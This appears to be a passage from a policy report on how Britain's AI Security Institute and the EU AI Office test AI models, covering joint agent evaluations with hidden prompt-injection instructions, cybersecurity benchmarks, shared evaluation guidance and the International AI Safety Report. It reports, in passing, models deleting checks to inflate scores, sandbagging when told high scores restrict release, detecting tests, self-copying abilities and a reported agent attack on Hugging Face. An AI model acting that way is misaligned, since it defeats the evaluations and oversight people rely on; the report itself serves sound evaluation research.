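By July 2025 the members had moved from chatbots to agents. Agents are harder to test, because the tester has to judge a whole series of actions and the tools may break on the way. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, give the full results, and they call the exercise the largest that Network members had run. (Judging by Singapore AISI's *Evaluation Report on “Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains”*, the full report first came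 out later in 2025, and a further copy followed in January 2026.)

For its strand, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, Singapore took most of the tasks from public benchmarks, and Kenya wrote ten new ones. The tools were simulations, so an agent that "transferred" money moved nothing. There were three kinds of situation:

- The user asks for something harmful, such as a fake identity. The agent passes if it refuses.
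- The user asks for something harmless, but a file or web page that the agent opens contains a hidden instruction, for instance to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent passes if it does not carry out that instruction, but fails if it refuses the user's own request.
- The request is harmless but careless. The user may want the agent to post a file of tweets, one of which contains a password. The agent passes if it leaves the password out or asks first.

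Singapore ran 156 tasks in each of nine languages, once per model. The larger, closed-weight model passed 46 percent on average, and the smaller, open-weight model passed 23 percent. The best combinations of model and risk reached only 60 to 70 percent, compared with about 99 percent for chatbots in the language exercise. The gap suggests that safeguards work less well when a model can act, though the models and tasks also differed.

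An agent can have a low pass rate without behaving dangerously, because it may fail harmless requests when it cannot operate the tools. In English, this affected about 30 percent of the harmless tasks. Incompetence can also make an agent look safe. On leaks, the smaller model did 8 points better in Farsi than in English, but the Canadian annotators suspected that it often couldn't follow the hidden Farsi instructions. They expected models to become less safe in Farsi as they got better at the language, so a good score for one model may not hold for the next.

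The two AI judges disagreed with human annotators on about 23 and 28 percent of the tasks, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, and were usually too lenient. The annotators also sometimes disagreed with each other, for instance on whether an agent does harm if it sends a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. Some were quicker than others to mark a task as impossible to assess.

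Such choices affect the published numbers. In the main results, the highest disagreement between people and the weaker judge in any language is 41 percent. The section on Mandarin Chinese reports 45 percent for fraud and 65 percent for leaks, which cannot average to 41 or less. According to that section, the high figures are partly due to tasks that the annotators had marked as impossible to assess, which the main calculation leaves out. So the teams seem to have calculated the same measure in different ways, even though they shared a guide, a spreadsheet and the same outputs.

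France and South Korea also ran their own variations. South Korea tested the larger model at eleven temperatures (a setting for randomness), with five runs at each, and found no significant effect on safety. France rewrote the AI judge's instructions and tested them on a different model. AISI does not list the AI Office among the members it credits with work on this strand.

### The cybersecurity tests

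In the British-led strand, AISI, the AI Office and Australia ran agents on the same two benchmarks. This was the AI Office's first hands-on testing in a joint exercise. The European Commission described the office's contribution as "deep technical expertise" on evaluating general-purpose AI models. The office's staff also helped analyse the logs, with colleagues from Australia, Canada, Kenya and South Korea.

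InterCode and Cybench both use "capture the flag" tasks, in which the agent has to find a hidden string of characters, the flag, by decoding a file or exploiting a weakness in a program. InterCode has 79 tasks, and Cybench has 40 at a professional level. The testers used a version of Cybench by CAISI, the American institute, although the United States is not listed as a participant in the agent exercise.

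The testers first agreed on a baseline. Each agent worked in an isolated environment where it could run Bash commands and Python programs. It had ten attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt. A full run of both benchmarks therefore took 1,190 attempts per model. AISI proposed code that translated each model's messages and tool calls into Inspect's standard format. The two models, both open, appear as Model E and Model F in the published results.

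The three bodies then divided up the settings, changed one at a time and left the rest alone.

| Setting | Values tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E did worse at high values, Model F hardly changed |
| Attempts per task | Up to 10 | Uncertainty stopped falling after about 5 |
| Token limit | 2.5 and 5 million | Almost no additional successes |
| Instructions | Two alternatives to the baseline | Slightly lower averages |
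| Tools | No Python, or no bash | Slightly lower scores, far more tokens |

Temperature controls how random a model's choices are. The model gives each possible next token a score z, and the software picks a token with probability proportional to e^(z/T), where T is the temperature. If one token is four times as likely as another at T = 1, it is about twelve times as likely at T = 0.55 and a little over three times as likely at T = 1.15. When the temperature was raised from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on InterCode fell by about 39 percent. The model tried a much wider variety of actions, but most of the added variety was useless.

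Model F probably held steady because of two other settings. The testers had limited it to the 64 most likely tokens and excluded the least likely ones, which made up the last 5 percent of probability. Model E had no such limits. A tester who reported only the temperature would therefore have left out important settings.

To measure the effect of the token limit, the testers rescored the finished attempts under lower limits, counting an attempt as a success only if the agent had found the flag within that limit. With 150,000 tokens, both models would have solved barely 5 percent of Cybench, roughly half of what they solved with the full limit. Beyond about a million tokens, extra tokens barely raised the scores.

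Model E hit the token limit in about 81 percent of its failed attempts on Cybench, but doubling the limit hardly helped because the model tended to repeat itself. Model F more often called a tool that let it give up. The testers had to check both why attempts stopped and what effect a higher limit had before they could tell whether a model had failed because it ran out of tokens or because it couldn't find a new approach.

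Model F solved 45 of the 79 InterCode tasks in some attempts but not others, and Model E did the same with 39. The result of a single attempt would therefore have depended partly on luck for about half the tasks. Singapore's strand had only one run per task, so its results for individual tasks deserve more caution than the British-led ones.

Changes to the tools and instructions had smaller effects than one might expect. When the testers removed the Python tool but left Python installed, the agents often ran it from the command line. Model F then used about 120 times as many tokens on InterCode. When the testers added instructions to reason in steps, Model E's success rate on InterCode fell from 67.5 to 62.0 percent. Adding a worked example lowered Model F's success rate from 56.5 to 50.8 percent.

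To separate such effects from chance, the testers used HiBayES, AISI's statistical software. The model they fitted with it predicts how many of the ten attempts at a task succeed. It allows for some tasks being harder than others and for tasks within one benchmark resembling each other, and estimates each setting's effect. Only higher temperature, for Model E, had a clear effect. The choice of benchmark mattered far more than any setting. However, the version they chose lets the effect of temperature, but not of instructions, differ between the two AI models. It could therefore have missed a drop that mainly affected Model F on InterCode, which weakens the finding that instructions had no significant effect.

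### Faults in the test environments

Some failures had little to do with the agents. In InterCode's task 79, the instructions told the agent to use a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was actually named "encrypt.py". According to Seah and colleagues, this mistake directly caused 4 of the 10 attempts to fail. If those four had succeeded, the score for the task would have been 40 percentage points higher, but the score for the whole benchmark, with 790 attempts, would have risen by only about half a point.

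Many faults together could do more. The testers searched the InterCode logs for phrases such as "Service unavailable" and "Timeout" and found signs of a fault in 13 percent of Model E's failures and 40 percent of Model F's. A rough calculation shows what could be at stake. Model E succeeded in 67.5 percent of attempts at a temperature of 1.0 and Model F in 56.5 percent. Suppose that every failure with a fault in it would otherwise have been a success:

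- Model E: 67.5 + 0.13 × 32.5 ≈ 71.7 percent
- Model F: 56.5 + 0.40 × 43.5 ≈ 73.9 percent

In this extreme case the weaker model comes out ahead. The real effect was surely smaller, since Seah and colleagues think the agents could still have solved these tasks by another route. The search for phrases is also crude, because a "timeout" may mean either that the network failed or that the agent had started a calculation too slow to finish. When the testers had a language model scan the logs instead, it found broadly similar problems for both agents, which casts some doubt on the gap between 13 and 40 percent.

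That scan did flag another problem, failed internet access, in almost all of the roughly 40 "hard" tasks, which the testers defined as those with a success rate below half, and in very few easy ones. On task 7, for example, both agents failed all ten attempts, and at least one could not download a file that a tester opened in an ordinary browser. Some of these tasks may have been hard mainly because the agent was offline. A regulator who took such scores at face value could underestimate what a model would do with a working connection.

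### Comparing the testers with one another

The pilot is still the best public evidence of how far results differ between testers, but the AI Office did not test anything in it. In the cybersecurity strand, AISI, the AI Office and Australia ran the baseline to make sure their set-ups were consistent, so they presumably compared scores among themselves. But Seah and colleagues publish only combined results for the three bodies and do not say which of them changed which setting, so outsiders cannot check whether AISI and the AI Office got the same score for the same model.

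The two bodies did agree on a good deal beforehand, including the benchmarks, the software and the default settings. This agreement on method went further than in the pilot, where the teams had to find their differences afterwards. But the testers also shared any faults in the set-up, such as the wrong file name in task 79, which would have misled all of them. Identical scores from AISI and the AI Office would therefore have shown mainly that the set-up was reproducible.

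The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes the aim as better testing methods, "not ranking models". The members had no threshold at which a model would count as too dangerous, so the scores also should not be treated as a joint opinion on the models.

The strand ended with agreement on three recommendations for future tests: trying out settings on a few tasks before the full evaluation, setting the token limit beyond the point where more tokens help, and making sure every task can be solved in the environment provided. Members have since turned to written guidance, which the AI Security Institute presented in July 2026. No fourth joint test seems to have taken place by the end of November 2026.

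The explanation of the advice on settings mistakenly names Model F as the one that did worse at high temperatures. The detailed results name Model E in several places, so the labels were probably swapped. AISI's July 2025 summary has the same sentence, which was still there in the January 2026 copy. The advice holds for either model, but anyone who read only the summary would have picked the wrong one to run at a low temperature.

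## Shared software and written guidance for evaluations

AISI's software and many of its methods are public, so it can affect how the AI Office tests models even when the two are not testing together. AISI released Inspect, its software for writing and running evaluations, in May 2024. In July 2026 the members of the Network, including the EU, completed a guide to good practice in which they recommend Inspect and borrow several of AISI's methods.

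### How Inspect works

Inspect's users write each evaluation as a "task". In its guide to the software, UK AISI describes a task as three parts joined together:

- The dataset holds the test items. Each has an input (the prompt for the model) and a target (the ideal answer, or notes for grading).
- The solver produces an answer to each item. It can be a single call to the model or an agent that uses tools over many turns.
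- The scorer grades the answer by comparing text, by asking another model or by some custom rule.

For example, a dataset might contain the question "What is 17 times 6?" with the target 102. With the simplest solver, Inspect sends the question to the model and passes the reply to the scorer. The evaluator can switch to a solver that gives the model a calculator without changing the dataset or the scorer. Any change in the score comes from the calculator, or from chance, since a model's answers vary between runs. Inspect also keeps a detailed log of each run, so a second team can look up how the model arrived at a score.

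In the Network's pilot test, the three teams had to exchange code and logs to find out why their scores differed on the same maths questions. If all three had run the same Inspect task, they would have used the same rule for extracting the answer from the start, and logs in a single format would have made any remaining difference easier to trace. Shared software would also help companies. They could face a patchwork of overlapping tests if every government develops its own standards, according to an opinion piece published by the think tank CEPA.

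Shared software doesn't guarantee comparable scores, though, because two teams can run the same task with different length limits or on differently hosted copies of a model.

Inspect has spread well beyond the British government. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* names two independent testing organisations as users: Apollo Research, which dropped its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, and METR, which built its platform on Inspect. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, offers more than 200 ready-made evaluations. Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, maintains it and now accepts code only from contributors it has approved in advance.

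### Inspect in the EU

AISI says that "other government institutions" have adopted Inspect but does not name them. The AI Office may be one of them, but there seems to be no public record that the AI Office, its evaluation contractors or the Joint Research Centre (the Commission's in-house science service) use Inspect in their regular work.

The best evidence that the AI Office has used Inspect is the agent exercise of July 2025, for which AISI proposed code based on Inspect's format. The office's staff therefore almost certainly used the software then, although the European Commission did not name it when announcing the results. Four months earlier, in March 2025, *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) counted 16 models that AISI had evaluated and noted that the AI Office had not yet carried out any technical evaluations. The paper listed sharing evaluation tools as something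 the two bodies could do, even though anyone could already download Inspect.

An earlier article on an EU website, Interoperable Europe's *Inspect, the UK government backed open source AI testing platform* (2024), suggests that such software could help companies comply with the AI Act, but does not mention any use by the Commission.

The AI Office has meanwhile sought contractors through a tender, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, which divides the work into six lots. Five cover particular risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and sociotechnical risks. For each of these, contractors are to build new evaluation tools "private to the Commission" and fit existing public evaluations into a common framework. Lot 6 is for an "agentic evaluation interface", made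 up of software, cloud support and a methodology for testing models on complex tasks.

Much of Lot 6 resembles software and guidance that AISI publishes for free. Its Engineering Playbook, published in the summer of 2026, explains how to isolate untrusted code, manage calls to model providers and host very large models. AISI released Inspect under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and alter the software, so the Lot 6 contractor could build on it without asking permission. But the Commission might prefer software that it controls.

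Two contractors have described their part in the work. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) describes a three-year project on weapons risks by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, SecureBio and SaferAI, with Equistamp as a subcontractor for "evaluation engineering". The consultancy Technopolis Group says it will work on sociotechnical risks. Neither FAR.AI's announcement nor the tender notice mentions Inspect, but texts this short would probably not discuss software, so the omission is weak evidence of whether the work will use it.

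Even if the contractors use Inspect, AISI could not repeat the Commission's private tests unless the Commission shared the questions. There is good reason to keep them secret, because a developer may train a model on published questions, knowingly or not, and the model then scores higher than it would on new ones.

### The consensus list of February 2026

The Network's written guidance began with a list of points on which members had agreed, mostly in San Diego. The AI Security Institute, whose country coordinates the Network, published eight:

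1. Evaluators should specify what an evaluation is for before they develop or run it.
2. They should explain their methods and choices well enough for others to repeat the work.
3. They should fit the set-up to the purpose, which may be to find a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use.
4. They should check the quality of their results, for instance by reading transcripts, even when resources are short.
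5. They should report each evaluation separately and describe the elicitation they used.
6. They should make the main findings understandable to non-specialists.
7. They should strengthen validity with uncertainty estimates and realistic test conditions.
8. They should consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently across them.

Most of these are uncontroversial. The third is more useful than it looks because it addresses a problem from the pilot. The American and British teams prompted the model differently and got different reading comprehension scores. On this view, both scores are acceptable if each team says whether it was trying to measure the model's best or ordinary performance.

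NIST describes the same list more narrowly, as practices for automated evaluations, and calls the consensus "preliminary". It also says the list reflects many of the efforts of CAISI, the American institute, including its draft guidance on benchmarks.

Members did not settle whether evaluators need risk models, how flexible report templates should be, what to prioritise, what to publish, or how to test a whole AI system as opposed to the model inside it. The AI Security Institute reported that by the Seoul meeting in July, three institutes had published papers on the last three of these questions. France advised evaluators to work out which decision a test will inform and to begin with light testing. Canada argued for as much openness as possible, except about details that would help attackers or spoil the test. For testing whole systems, Singapore recommended realistic test environments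 and a mix of human and automatic grading.

AISI's report lists no paper on risk models. The AI Office had in effect provided for them in its own tender, which has contractors hold workshops with the office to produce risk models, scenarios and thresholds before working on evaluations. A regulator needs this work more than a research institute does, because it may have to justify an order to a company by the harm it expects.

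### The July guidance: from purpose to benchmark

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide from the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is for third-party evaluators, meaning testers other than the developer. The European Commission's AI Office has been consulting experts on how independent and how qualified such evaluators must be. The guide covers evaluations that a program or another model grades automatically, and is written for evaluators who will use existing tests.

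Evaluators should first write down why they are testing, then define the "construct", the ability they want to measure. If it has several parts, they should measure each one separately. For example, an evaluator may want to find out whether a model could help a beginner break into a company's network. A multiple-choice quiz on computer security tests the model's knowledge of the subject, but not whether it can give working instructions in the right order, which the beginner needs. An evaluator who notices this can look for a better benchmark or make a more modest claim.

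When choosing a benchmark, evaluators should read some of the questions and check how difficult they are. A benchmark is "saturated" once the leading models all score so highly that it can no longer be used to tell them apart. Human scores on the same questions also help, because a model's score of 10 percent may be poor or impressive depending on how well people do.

The members also warn that evaluators who rely on automatic grading may drift towards testing abilities that a machine can easily score, rather than the ones they care about. They advise evaluators to justify any use of automation and to compare the AI judge with human graders on a sample of answers. This advice comes from their joint tests, where AI judges often disagreed with people.

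### Elicitation and the data split

The guide treats capability elicitation as a series of experiments. The evaluator changes the prompt or a setting, then records the change, the reason for it and its effect. Scoring has to stay the same for every model, but prompts may differ if the aim is to learn what each model can do at its best.

An evaluation report is of little use unless it states the scoring rule, because the rule can greatly change the result. Suppose a model solves a problem in 10 percent of its attempts, and each attempt is independent. If the evaluator allows ten attempts and counts the problem as solved when at least one succeeds, the model has about a 65 percent chance of passing (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The same model will almost never pass if the evaluator requires most of the ten attempts to succeed.

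All this adjusting creates a new danger, which the members call one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation: an evaluator may tune the prompt on the same questions that supply the final score. To prevent this, they recommend dividing the benchmark into three sets that share no items. With 100 items, the division could look like this:

| Set | Items | What the evaluator does with it |
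|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 3 (the guide suggests 2 to 5) | Reads the answers by hand and looks for misunderstandings |
| Tuning | 72 (70 to 80 percent) | Compares prompts and settings |
| Evaluation | 25 (20 to 30 percent) | Runs the chosen set-up and reports the score |

To see what goes wrong without the split, suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on all 100 items, and the prompts are in fact equally good: with any of them, the model would get 60 percent right in the long run. Luck moves each score up or down by about 5 points (√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.049). If the 20 scores vary independently, the best of them will be about 69 on average. An evaluator who picks that prompt and reports its score has overstated the model's ability by 9 points and has found nothing except a lucky prompt. (Real prompts tend to succeed and fail on the same items, so the error would usually be smaller.)

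With the split, the evaluator still picks a lucky prompt, because the best score on the 72 items will average about 71. But the evaluator reports the prompt's score on the other 25 items, which played no part in the choice. The luck does not carry over to those items, so the expected score is 60 again.

The split makes the reported score less precise. With only 25 items, the typical error from chance is almost 10 points, so a model with a true score of 60 could easily get 50 or 70. The split would leave 8 to 12 of Cybench's 40 hacking tasks for the reported result. More attempts per task would not fully solve this, because the model might happen to be good at those particular tasks. The members describe the percentages as a rule of thumb and say that the absolute number of items used for exploring and tuning usually matters more. For small benchmarks, the number left for the final score deserves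 at least as much attention.

### Running, logging and debugging

Evaluators should start with small runs and fix what breaks before doing a full run. They should number each version of the evaluation and keep complete logs of both the model's work and the AI judge's grading. They should also record the model version, the company hosting it, the exact version of the code and all settings, and label each log so that nobody mistakes a trial run for the final result. Inspect and Moonshot, a Singaporean counterpart, do part of this automatically.

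The advice on debugging covers several ways a score can mislead. A model may inflate its score by finding the answers online or deleting the checks it is supposed to pass. The members recommend cutting internet access where a task does not need it. But cutting access for a task that does need it, as seems to have happened in the agent exercise, makes the score too low.

A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that testers saw agents remark on the simulation during the agent exercise, in at least two cases in English for one model and five for the other. Evaluators can count and report such remarks, but a model may also detect a test without mentioning it, and the members concede that measuring this is still a research problem.

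The members' advice for detecting faulty copies of a model looks too weak. Hosting companies sometimes run a compressed or wrongly configured copy, which performs worse than the original. The members tell evaluators to check for this by comparing results on the exploratory set with scores published by the developer or by others, but that set may have only five items. If the published score is 80 percent and the faulty copy's true score is 60 percent, the faulty copy would still get at least four of the five items right about a third of the time, and a sound copy would get three or fewer right about a quarter of the time. Evaluators would do better to use the tuning set for this check.

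### Whose work the guidance rests on

The members built mainly on NIST AI 800-2, the American guidance on automated benchmark tests. They took three test design principles from it (comparability, realistic conditions and cost control) and refer readers to it for detail at most stages. They cite the initial public draft, which NIST may still change.

AISI's influence is strongest on elicitation. The three-way split comes from AISI's protocol, and the members use the term "capability elicitation" where NIST uses "performance optimisation". Their bibliography of 27 works includes three AISI blog posts, a paper on AISI's statistical software HiBayES, and a paper AISI wrote with CAISI on reading logs. Singapore contributed Moonshot, which the members always mention together with Inspect, and a starter kit for testing applications.

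Two works in the bibliography come from the EU side. One is the EU's Code of Practice. In a footnote on validity, the members note that the Code requires evaluations to meet standards of validity and reproducibility, but they take no procedure from it. The other is *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026), an article they recommend to evaluators with limited resources. Nine of its 22 authors listed the AI Office as an affiliation and two listed the Joint Research Centre, though they wrote in a personal capacity.

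Mougan and colleagues start from EU law's requirement that the Commission act proportionately, a legal problem that AISI does not have. Before the Commission makes a company run a test, it must be able to show that the test reveals enough about the risk, that no less burdensome test would do the job equally well, and that the burden does not clearly outweigh the benefit.

One worked example compares three existing methods for testing whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. HonestCyberEval is cheap and points the model to the relevant code. BountyBench is closer to how security experts work but takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers the most flaws and appears to be the most expensive. A regulator could start with HonestCyberEval and require the others only if there were signs of higher risk, since a model that fails even with heavy hints is unlikely to succeed without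 them.

The French paper on priorities gives similar advice about starting with light tests. But this approach depends on good elicitation, because a badly prompted model may fail the light test and the regulator would then stop testing too early. Mougan and colleagues also want tests to be realistic, closely tied to the risk and sensitive to differences between models, much as the Network does. This is fair evidence that the AI Office's technical staff and AISI judge tests by similar standards, though both also draw on general ideas about measurement that long predate them.

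The AI Office had less say over method in the joint tests. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) used the published reports to record who designed each exercise and who ran the models. They credit Britain with both roles in all three exercises. The AI Office ran models in one exercise and has no recorded design role in any, so they use it as their example of "execution without design". They warn that a missing record does not prove that a body played no part. The July guide names no individual authors, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it the AI Office wrote.

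### What the guidance leaves out

The guide does not cover how to build new evaluations or interpret results. It also excludes tests of AI agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, assessments that need expert graders, tests of how a model tends to behave, "open-world" evaluations (a newer field), and human uplift studies, which compare what people can do with and without a model's help.

These exclusions cover much of what the AI Office wants from its contractors, including attacks on safeguards, uplift studies, an interface for testing agents and new private evaluations. They also cover AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which tests agents. The members say that many of their recommendations apply to agents too, and they refer readers to NIST, METR and academic work for the details.

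For uplift studies, they recommend a RAND guide whose title uses "GPAI", the usual EU abbreviation for general-purpose AI. The guide's first author, Patricia Paskov, also co-wrote the article by Mougan and colleagues.

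## The International AI Safety Report

In their July guide, the Network's members explain how to run a test but not how to interpret the result. The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing AISI and the AI Office have to a shared interpretation. It reviews published research on what general-purpose AI can do, what harm it might cause and how to limit it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, AISI helps to run it, and an adviser from the AI Office sits on the panel that comments on its drafts.

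### From Bletchley to the second edition

The governments at the Bletchley Park summit agreed on 2 November 2023 to support a scientific review of AI's capabilities and risks. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) required the review to summarise existing research, keep to a "narrowly defined scope" and make no policy recommendations. Britain, as host, commissioned Bengio and promised a secretariat. The statement lists 29 countries and the EU as represented. New Zealand, which is not on the list, later joined the panel, bringing the number of countries on it to 30.

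| Published | Edition | Summit | Who nominated the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Interim report | Seoul | 30 countries, the EU, the UN |
| January 2025 | First full report | Paris | 30 countries, the EU, the UN, the OECD |
| February 2026 | Second report | India | 29 countries, the EU, the UN, the OECD |

The team also published two short updates between the full editions, the first in October 2025. In an opinion piece quoted in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, they argued that the field was "advancing far too fast" for one report a year. The second edition runs to 220 pages and covers research published before December 2025.

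### Who writes it and who decides

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the procedure in February 2024. The Chair picks the writers and a group of senior advisers, and has the final say on scope and wording. Governments and international bodies nominate the panel's members, who meet at least twice and comment on drafts. If the members can't agree, the Chair decides. Anyone who still disagrees with the near-final text can have that view recorded in a footnote or an appendix.

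Those rules applied to the first report and its interim version. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe much the same process in the second edition. Outside specialists read early drafts, and then the panel, the senior advisers, companies and civil society groups review a consolidated draft. The writers "consider feedback" and use it "where appropriate". The one difference is that the writing team, led by the Chair, now jointly has "full discretion" over the content, while he keeps ultimate responsibility. A government can therefore comment on a sentence and argue against it, but cannot block it.

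The AI Security Institute wrote in May 2024 that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had inspired the report. Governments approve the climate panel's summaries for policymakers line by line, which is slow but makes the text hard for them to disown. No government approves the AI report this way, so it can include unwelcome findings more easily, but a government's participation reveals less about what it believes.

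A government commits to very little by backing the report. It nominates a panel member, who is supposed to "share and promote the findings" at home, according to the panel list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio and colleagues state that the panel gave only technical feedback, and that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair or the governments that supported it. Britain and the EU both back the report, which is weak evidence that they agree in their findings and mainly suggests that neither objects to the text enough to withdraw its support.

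### What each side contributes

Britain contributes far more of the work. The second edition names 14 people in the secretariat, nine from AISI and five from Mila, a research institute in Montreal. Britain also commissioned this edition, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, which describes AISI's role as "operational support".

Under the 2024 rules, the secretariat advises the Chair on which writers to recruit, collects the panel's comments, coordinates the resulting edits and helps make the text suitable for policymakers. The Chair can overrule it on all of these, but people who sort several hundred comments and propose edits usually have some influence over the result. The British state also owns the copyright, though it lets anyone reuse the text under an open licence.

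The Bletchley statement gives no sum for any of this, and the British contribution is most visible in staff. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said the UK would provide the secretariat only until the participating countries agreed on a "suitable long-term international home". According to the government's press release, talks at the UN and in the Network would inform that choice. A year later the secretariat was still at AISI, with Mila's help.

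As of July 2025, Britain's panel member was Chris Johnson, chief scientific adviser at DSIT, then AISI's parent department. The EU's member was Juha Heikkilä, adviser for artificial intelligence at the AI Office, who works on the international side of the Commission's AI strategy. He is a policy official, so his seat alone does not show that the office's testers contributed to the text. France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain had their own nominees.

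Both bodies have contributed to the report, as Thurnherr and colleagues note, but in different ways. No writer of the second edition lists AISI or the AI Office as an employer. The two bodies are also linked to the text through people who work elsewhere. Patricia Paskov, who co-wrote the article on proportionality with AI Office staff, is in the writing group. Malcolm Murray, who led one of the chapters, works at SaferAI, a member of the consortium developing tests of weapons risks for the Commission.

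The AI Office also gets scientific advice from a panel of 60 independent experts that the European Commission recruited under the AI Act. They advise on how to classify and evaluate models, and they can alert the office to systemic risks. This panel is easy to confuse with Bengio's, which has no role in enforcing the law.

### The United States withdraws

The July 2025 panel list included an American, Abby Warren, a lawyer at the Commerce Department. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), lists no American nominee and puts the number of countries at 29. The United States is the only one missing from the earlier 30. Bengio has said the Americans commented on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. The Commerce Department has not explained why, so it is unclear whether the administration disliked the text or was simply leaving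 another international project.

The effect on the content was probably small. Many of the writers work at American universities, China kept its seat, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed the text.

A year earlier in Paris, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign a declaration that the EU signed. This time Britain and the EU both supported the report. The change has limited significance, because the Paris text was a political statement and the report places no obligations on the governments that support it. It does show that Britain was willing to stay in an international project on AI safety after the United States had left.

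### Cyberattacks

The second edition sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and "systemic risks". AISI and the AI Office both work on the risks of cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control.

The International AI Safety Report finds strong evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks. It is much less certain that AI has made attacks more common or more severe, since better detection could also explain a recorded rise. In November 2025, one developer reported that an attacker had automated 80 to 90 percent of the work in an intrusion, with people stepping in only for critical decisions. Nobody had yet reported a fully autonomous attack on a real target.

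Test results were uneven. One AI system finished in the top 3 percent of a hacking competition for high-school students but failed to solve any challenges in a professional one. The chapter's best-known number is 77 percent. In its summary of the chapter, the International AI Safety Report states that an AI agent found that share of the vulnerabilities in real software and so placed in the top 5 percent of more than 400 mostly human teams. The summary seems to combine two contests, because in the main text the 77 percent comes from a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which the finalists used AI systems to search for vulnerabilities.

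The chart of progress in this chapter uses Cybench, which the Network's members ran in two joint tests, and CyberGym and HonestCyberEval, which Mougan and colleagues compared in the article on proportionality. People on both sides thus rely on some of the same public benchmarks. This makes it easier for them to agree on how capable a model is, but it also exposes them to the same mistakes if the benchmarks are poor. Bengio and colleagues warn that tests can overstate a model's capabilities if the questions have leaked, or understate them if elicitation is poor. Outsiders have reportedly given some models better tools and got more out of them than the tests before release had found.

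The International AI Safety Report leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI. A model that finds a software flaw can help either side, and the outcome depends partly on who gets access. This matters more to the AI Office, as a regulator, than to the AI Security Institute, as a research body. If the AI Office made a developer block all requests about software flaws, that would also hinder the people who repair them.

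### Biological and chemical weapons

In one test, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a weapon.

The implications for actual attacks are less clear. Experts disagree about whether equipment, controlled materials and practical skill would still stop most beginners, and about whether AI mainly helps people who already have expertise or brings in people who have none. To test the risk from beginners, evaluators should compare how far untrained people get with and without a model. That study could give reassuring results even if the model saves a trained chemist months of work, so the risk from experts needs a different test.

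The evidence from such studies is mixed. Earlier ones found little or no effect, but they were small and used older models. A newer one found that models without safeguards gave substantial help with stand-in tasks. That result comes from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4, so the developer was measuring the risk of its own product. Anthropic had no obvious reason to exaggerate that risk, but an independent repeat would be valuable. Testers also have to use harmless substitutes for the real procedures, because a realistic experiment could break national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. AISI and the AI Office's contractors face the same constraint.

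Specialised biological software raises a separate problem. In one survey of the best-performing tools, 23 percent had high potential for misuse, and 61.5 percent of those were fully open source. About 14 percent of the tools surveyed (0.23 × 0.615) therefore had high potential for misuse and were free for anyone to download. Another survey found safeguards of any kind in only 3 percent of 375 tools. The Institute and the AI Office can do little about this by persuading the large AI companies.

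### Loss of control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Three things would have to come together:

1. The system is capable of undermining human control, for instance by evading oversight, carrying out long plans or copying itself to other computers.
2. It has a tendency to use those abilities in harmful ways, because somebody directs it to or because its goals conflict with what people intended.
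3. People have placed it where it has the access and the permissions to do harm.

The International AI Safety Report judged that current systems lacked the necessary abilities. Some of its evidence came from AISI, which had tested two models on tasks needed for self-copying. The models did well at obtaining computing power and less consistently on the other tasks. Models had also become better at telling a test from real use, which is more worrying for any testing body. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual when told that a high score would restrict their release.

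Experts disagree most here. Some think AI could cause human extinction, while others consider this implausible, either because AI will never have the necessary abilities or because people monitoring it would catch the behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues trace the dispute to different expectations about AI's future abilities, behaviour and use. Tests of today's models do not settle those expectations, so AISI and the AI Office could get identical results and still disagree about the danger.

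### How quickly the findings aged

The International AI Safety Report covers evidence up to December 2025, and some of its conclusions soon needed revision. It said that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage cyberattacks. By the spring of 2026, models were completing AISI's 32-step attack on a practice network. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the General Assembly set up in August 2025 and that Bengio co-chairs, examined that incident. In its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio says that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it "came together in a real system". These are almost exactly the three conditions from February.

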